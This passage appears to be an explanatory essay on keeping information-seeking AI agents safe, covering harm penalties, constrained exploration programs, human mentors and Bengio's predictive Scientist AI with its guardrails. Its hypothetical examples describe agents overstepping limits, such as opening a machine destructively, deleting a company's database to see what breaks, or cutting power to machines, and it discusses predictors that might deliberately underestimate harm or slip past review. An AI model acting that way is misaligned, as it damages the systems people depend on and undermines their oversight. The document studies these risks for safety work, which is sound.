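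Researchers could test whether an agent that maximizes information gain would choose a destructive experiment by simulating a sealed machine with eight equally likely mechanisms and never resetting it. Opening the case would reveal the mechanism in one step, yielding 3 bits, but would stop the machine permanently. Three harmless tests would yield the same 3 bits, at 1 bit per step. While the machine was running, the agent could also spend a step watching how it wears, which would yield v bits.

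An agent that discounts information by 5% per step would compare two plans:

open the case now = 3 bits

run the tests, then watch = 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + v × 0.95³ / 0.05, or about 2.85 + 17.1v bits

The ideal agent opens the case if v is below about 0.009 bits and otherwise leaves it closed. If it discounts by 50% per step, it opens the case if v is below 1.5 bits, because watching forever is worth only 2v at that rate.

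Researchers can already calculate what the ideal agent will do, so it would be more useful to test agents such as MAX, Plan2Explore or a language model rewarded for gaining information. They could vary v and the number of spare machines, and record how often each agent opened the case. To estimate how often the danger arises outside the simulation, they would also need realistic estimates of how much destructive and harmless tests reveal about real systems.

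The experiment would need two controls to show why an agent broke the machine. In one, the agent has a hammer that smashes the machine without revealing anything. In the other, the agent already knows the mechanism. An agent that destroys the machine just as often in these conditions is not doing it to learn the mechanism.

Investigators would face the same problem if an agent with real permissions damaged a system, for example by deleting a company's database. The agent might have mistaken the database for a test copy, needed the disk space for another task, or wanted to see which programs would stop working. Only the last is an experiment. Investigators could replay the incident on a copy of the system after telling the agent which programs depend on the database. If it had deleted the database only to find that out, it would no longer have a reason to do so.

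## Restraints that have to be added to the objective

An agent that deletes a company's database to see which programs stop working may be doing what its objective rewards. Designers who want to prevent this have to add something to the objective. They can penalize the agent for harm, confine it to actions they believe are safe, let a person explore on its behalf, or build a system that predicts but doesn't act. Each approach requires somebody to know something about the danger in advance.

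### A price on harm

The simplest addition is a term for harm:

score of a plan = expected information gain − λ × expected harm

Here λ is the number of bits needed to offset one unit of harm. The agent chooses a harmful experiment only if it yields more information than the best harmless plan, by at least λ bits for each unit of harm.

Suppose a designer subtracts 5 bits from the agent's score for each machine it breaks. Opening the machine in the steel case yields 3 bits and watching it yields 1, so the extra 2 bits are less than the penalty and the agent leaves the case closed. If the machine could have any of 1,024 equally likely mechanisms and watching still yielded 1 bit, opening it would yield 10 bits. The extra 9 bits would exceed the penalty, so the agent would open the case. A penalty of 10 bits would protect this machine, but not one with a million equally likely mechanisms.

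Any fixed penalty for harm fails to deter the agent if the experiment is informative enough. At 1,000 bits per human life, the penalty for killing all 8 billion people is 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte, about what an ordinary hard disk holds.

A penalty on damage works better when damage grows faster than information. Suppose the damage to the bridge grows with the square of the load, with one unit of damage at 1 tonne. Without a penalty, the agent keeps adding weight. A penalty of 0.01 bits per unit of damage stops it at about 8.4 tonnes, and a penalty a tenth as large stops it at about 27 tonnes. To choose a penalty that stops the agent in time, the designer therefore has to know roughly how much weight the bridge can bear.

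*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, a reward for information gain shrinks as the agent learns. A fixed penalty for harm is therefore easiest to outweigh early on, when the agent's forecasts of harm are also likely to be at their worst. If an experiment has a 1% chance of killing someone but the agent puts the chance at 0.01%, then with a penalty of 1,000 bits per death, the agent subtracts 0.1 bits from the experiment's expected reward instead of 10.

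The designer also has to define harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that it seems impossible to formally distinguish right from wrong behavior without listing every case. Even penalizing deaths is difficult, although they are easy to count. An agent penalized for every death, whatever the cause, has a reason to take control of people's lives to prevent accidents. If it is penalized only for deaths that it actively causes, it can leave a control group untreated without penalty.

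An infinite penalty for harm doesn't solve the problem, because almost every action carries some small risk of harm. The agent would choose whichever plan it estimated to be least risky and consider information only to break ties.

### A region the agent may explore

A designer can instead limit expected harm and let the agent maximize information within that limit. No amount of information then justifies exceeding it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) keeps harm separate from reward for a similar reason, so that an agent can't make up for harmful behavior by performing well. The limit is hard to apply because the agent doesn't know at the start which actions stay within it.

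ActSafe, the program that As and colleagues compared with the unconstrained explorer OPAX, deals with this by assuming the worst. It explores as follows:

1. It starts with at least one policy that somebody already knows to be safe.
2. It keeps a set of models of the environment that fit the data so far.
3. It estimates what each policy would cost under the worst of these models, and rules out any policy that could exceed the limit.
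4. It runs whichever remaining policy leads through the situations its models are most uncertain about.
5. It adds the results to its data, which narrows the set of models and can make more policies permissible, then returns to step 3.

Suppose a bridge must not sag by more than 12 millimeters, and the agent estimates that each tonne adds between 1 and 3 millimeters of sag. In the worst case, the bridge reaches that limit at 4 tonnes, so the agent may load no more than that. If tests at 4 tonnes narrow the range to between 1.8 and 2.2 millimeters, the permitted load rises to about 5.5 tonnes. If the true figure is 2, the permitted load approaches 6 tonnes as the agent learns. Because heavier loads are more informative, the agent tests at the highest permitted load, where a mistake about the limit does the most damage.

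As and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the idealized program stays within its limit in every episode, for a δ the designer chooses in advance. The proof assumes an initial safe policy, an environment that responds smoothly to the agent's actions, and models whose margins of error contain the truth. If the bridge would snap at 5 tonnes and none of the models allowed for that, the guarantee would not apply. The limit applies to average cost, so if each collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.1 per episode, the program may use a policy that collides in one episode out of ten.

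In the pendulum and cart tests, ActSafe stayed within its limits, but a version that planned with its best estimate instead of the worst case did not. ActSafe's caution made it do less well than the other programs when the researchers later gave them a task. On harder tasks with camera images, it broke the limits much less than rival programs did, but it first had 200,000 steps of practice with no penalty for unsafe behavior.

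Wendl and colleagues' newer program, SOOPER, relies on a cautious backup policy, which designers can train in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to the worst-case cost of taking that action and then following the backup. If the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the program allows an action with a worst-case cost of 5, but switches to the backup if the worst-case cost is 7. This example ignores the program's discounting of later costs. The researchers proved a guarantee like ActSafe's and tested the program on a real remote-controlled car that had to steer around tires to reach a goal. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its safety limit throughout learning and eventually earned about twice as much reward as the backup policy.

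SOOPER pursues rewards and information together. Wendl and colleagues criticize ActSafe for exploring before it starts on the task, since it may perform badly in the meantime. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes a program that reduces uncertainty only where its task requires. A knowledge-seeking agent has no task to limit what it explores, so it would continue until it had learned everything it could inside the permitted region.

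The program in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) is closer to a knowledge-seeking agent because it also has no task. It always tries the control setting it is most uncertain about, but chooses only from settings that will probably keep the system safe and leave it in a resettable state. It stops once its uncertainty about those settings falls below a chosen threshold.

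The reset rule excludes destructive experiments, since nobody can reset a machine that the agent has irreversibly taken apart. Brogat-Motte and colleagues give the example of a chemical reactor that operators can reset only before irreversible reactions begin. To start, the program needs one setting known to be safe and one from which a reset is possible.

However, an experiment can be reversible and still do harm. A person who is poisoned and recovers completely has still been ill. The designer therefore also has to define the safe region, which brings back the problem of defining harm. Resets are also much easier to arrange in a laboratory than in a city. SOOPER's car started over after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an unsolved problem.

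### A human mentor

When designers can't describe the safe region, they may still know a person who stays inside it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a theoretical agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It collects rewards in separate episodes and leaves exploration to a human mentor, who chooses every action in an exploratory episode. The chance that the mentor takes over is

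probability of handing over = min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant and the gain includes what the agent expects to learn about the mentor's behavior as well as the environment. With η = 0.1, the agent hands over 20% of the time when it expects to gain 2 bits, and always when it expects to gain 10 or more.

The agent needs the mentor less and less, because there is only so much to learn. If p is the chance of handing over, the rule means that an exploratory episode has an expected gain of at least p/η bits. Since such an episode happens with probability p, each episode contributes at least p²/η bits on average. The total can't exceed H, the entropy of the prior, so

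sum of p² over all episodes ≤ η × H

on average over the agent's hypotheses. If H is 100 bits and η is 0.1, the sum is at most 10, so the chance of handing over can be one half or more in at most 40 episodes on average. In the true environment the bound may be much larger, but Cohen and colleagues proved that it is still finite. They also proved that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as its mentor would. Both results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's actual way of behaving.

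Cohen and colleagues proved that agents that must try everything end up destroyed or incapacitated, and then proposed Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor and doesn't need separate episodes. At each step, Mentee considers letting the mentor act for one step, two steps, and so on. For a stretch of m steps, it multiplies the expected information gain per step by η and caps the result at 1. It averages these results over the stretch starting now and those that started up to m − 1 steps ago. The probability of handing over control is the weighted sum of these averages over all lengths, with weight 1/(m(m + 1)) for length m, so one-step stretches get half the weight and two-step stretches get a sixth.

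Mentee has similar guarantees. The chance that it hands control to its mentor falls to zero, and in the long run its rewards at least match the mentor's. In the mazes with traps, the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control on about 6.7% of steps. It earned more reward on average than its mentor or any of the three agents that explored for themselves.

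Mentee's safety depends on the mentor's caution. A mentor who walked into traps would lead the agent into them too, and the guarantee of matching the mentor's rewards would then be worth little. Cohen and colleagues also warn that only Mentee's exploration is safe. While collecting rewards, it could still generalize wrongly and cause a disaster.

A person could instead let the agent explore and veto its dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better when the person can recognize the danger in time. But a mentor may avoid a complicated and dangerous series of actions without recognizing it as dangerous, because it would never occur to them.

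A mentor wouldn't make a knowledge-seeking agent safe. Mentee uses information gain only to decide when to let its mentor act, and otherwise pursues rewards. A knowledge-seeking agent would use its own turns to run the experiments it would learn most from, including opening the steel case. If the mentor took every turn, the agent would learn only what the mentor's actions revealed. If that mentor only watched the machine, the agent would never gain more than 1 bit.

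### Predicting without acting

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, proposes separating knowledge from action. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a system that his organization, LawZero, is developing to do this. The system has a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to statements. The estimator gets no feedback during training about the effects of its predictions, so it isn't rewarded for predictions that bring about a particular outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues call this consequence invariance.

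When two theories fit the evidence equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues explain, the Scientist AI averages their predictions and, unlike a knowledge-seeking agent, doesn't look for an experiment to decide between them. After data from watching the shaft had narrowed the possible mechanisms from eight to four, it would give each of the four a probability of one quarter. It also doesn't run experiments itself.

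But somebody still has to open the case, or find a gentler test, to learn which mechanism is inside. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment generator to suggest such tests. It picks experiments at random, favoring those that would reveal more about which theory is true. To build it, the researchers would repeatedly sample a candidate experiment, a theory and an outcome that the theory predicts, then train a neural network on these samples to estimate information gain. People would run or simulate the experiments, and another copy of the Scientist AI would screen out dangerous or unethical ones.

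This brings back part of the original problem, because the score measures information but not harm. If the chance of suggesting an experiment were proportional to its gain, the generator would suggest opening the case three times as often as watching the shaft. It would still suggest harmless experiments, whereas a maximizer would always choose the experiment with the highest score.

The generator scores one experiment at a time, so it may favor dissecting a system that a patient knowledge-seeking agent would keep intact for later observations. The restraint has to come from the screening and from the people who run the experiments.

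### What the screening can miss

The screening program, or guardrail, estimates the chance that an experiment would do harm and blocks it if the chance is too high, however informative the experiment is. When a safety rule is ambiguous, the 2025 design estimates the chance that the experiment breaks at least one of several plausible readings of the rule. Because the limit applies to each experiment separately, the total risk can still become high over many experiments. A thousand independent experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

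*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative limit instead. Its guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it gives none. If the limit were a fivefold increase in the odds, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten, but allow one that raised the chance from 50% to 80%, which multiplies them by four.

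The 2026 paper also addresses the fear that the predictor might develop goals of its own and deliberately underestimate harm. The researchers proved that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C

Here R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training starts, at any level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors for their effects. They did not prove that either number is small in a real system.

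The theorem does not cover honest mistakes or people who misuse the predictor, and honest mistakes are a serious problem for informative experiments. A guardrail assessing the Swiss earthquake experiment would have to estimate how far the rupture might spread, and that estimate depends on what the experiment is meant to find out.

### Whether a predictor can stay out of the action

Critics of purely predictive AI worry that a system trained to be accurate might make the world easier to predict, as the agent did when it cut the power to the eight machines. Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that each training round uses a fixed dataset, so the predictor can't reduce its training error by changing the world. Later experimental results can enter the next round's data, but the current round doesn't reward the predictor for influencing them. This is a good answer as long as developers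 don't choose between versions of the predictor by how well they predict after release.

Some predictions also help make themselves true. If a forecast of a bank run would cause one and a forecast of calm would prevent it, either forecast would be accurate once made, and the system has to choose between them. The 2026 design leaves this choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can inspect.

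A harder objection is that whether a system predicts or acts depends partly on how people use it. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if somebody always plays its highest-rated move. Similarly, if a laboratory robot automatically ran the experiment with the highest estimated information gain and fed the result back to the predictor, the robot and predictor together would be an information-maximizing agent, even if the predictor had no goals. The 2025 paper acknowledges that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query could turn it into an agent, and the 2026 theorem doesn't cover agents built around the predictor.

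Starting with a predictor still has an advantage. An agent trained to achieve an outcome may look for ways around attempts to stop it. A predictor that works as intended gives the same estimate of an experiment's harm whether or not anyone plans to run it, so a person can read the estimate and refuse to allow it. That protection disappears if a laboratory runs experiments faster than people can review them and lets the robot proceed without approval.
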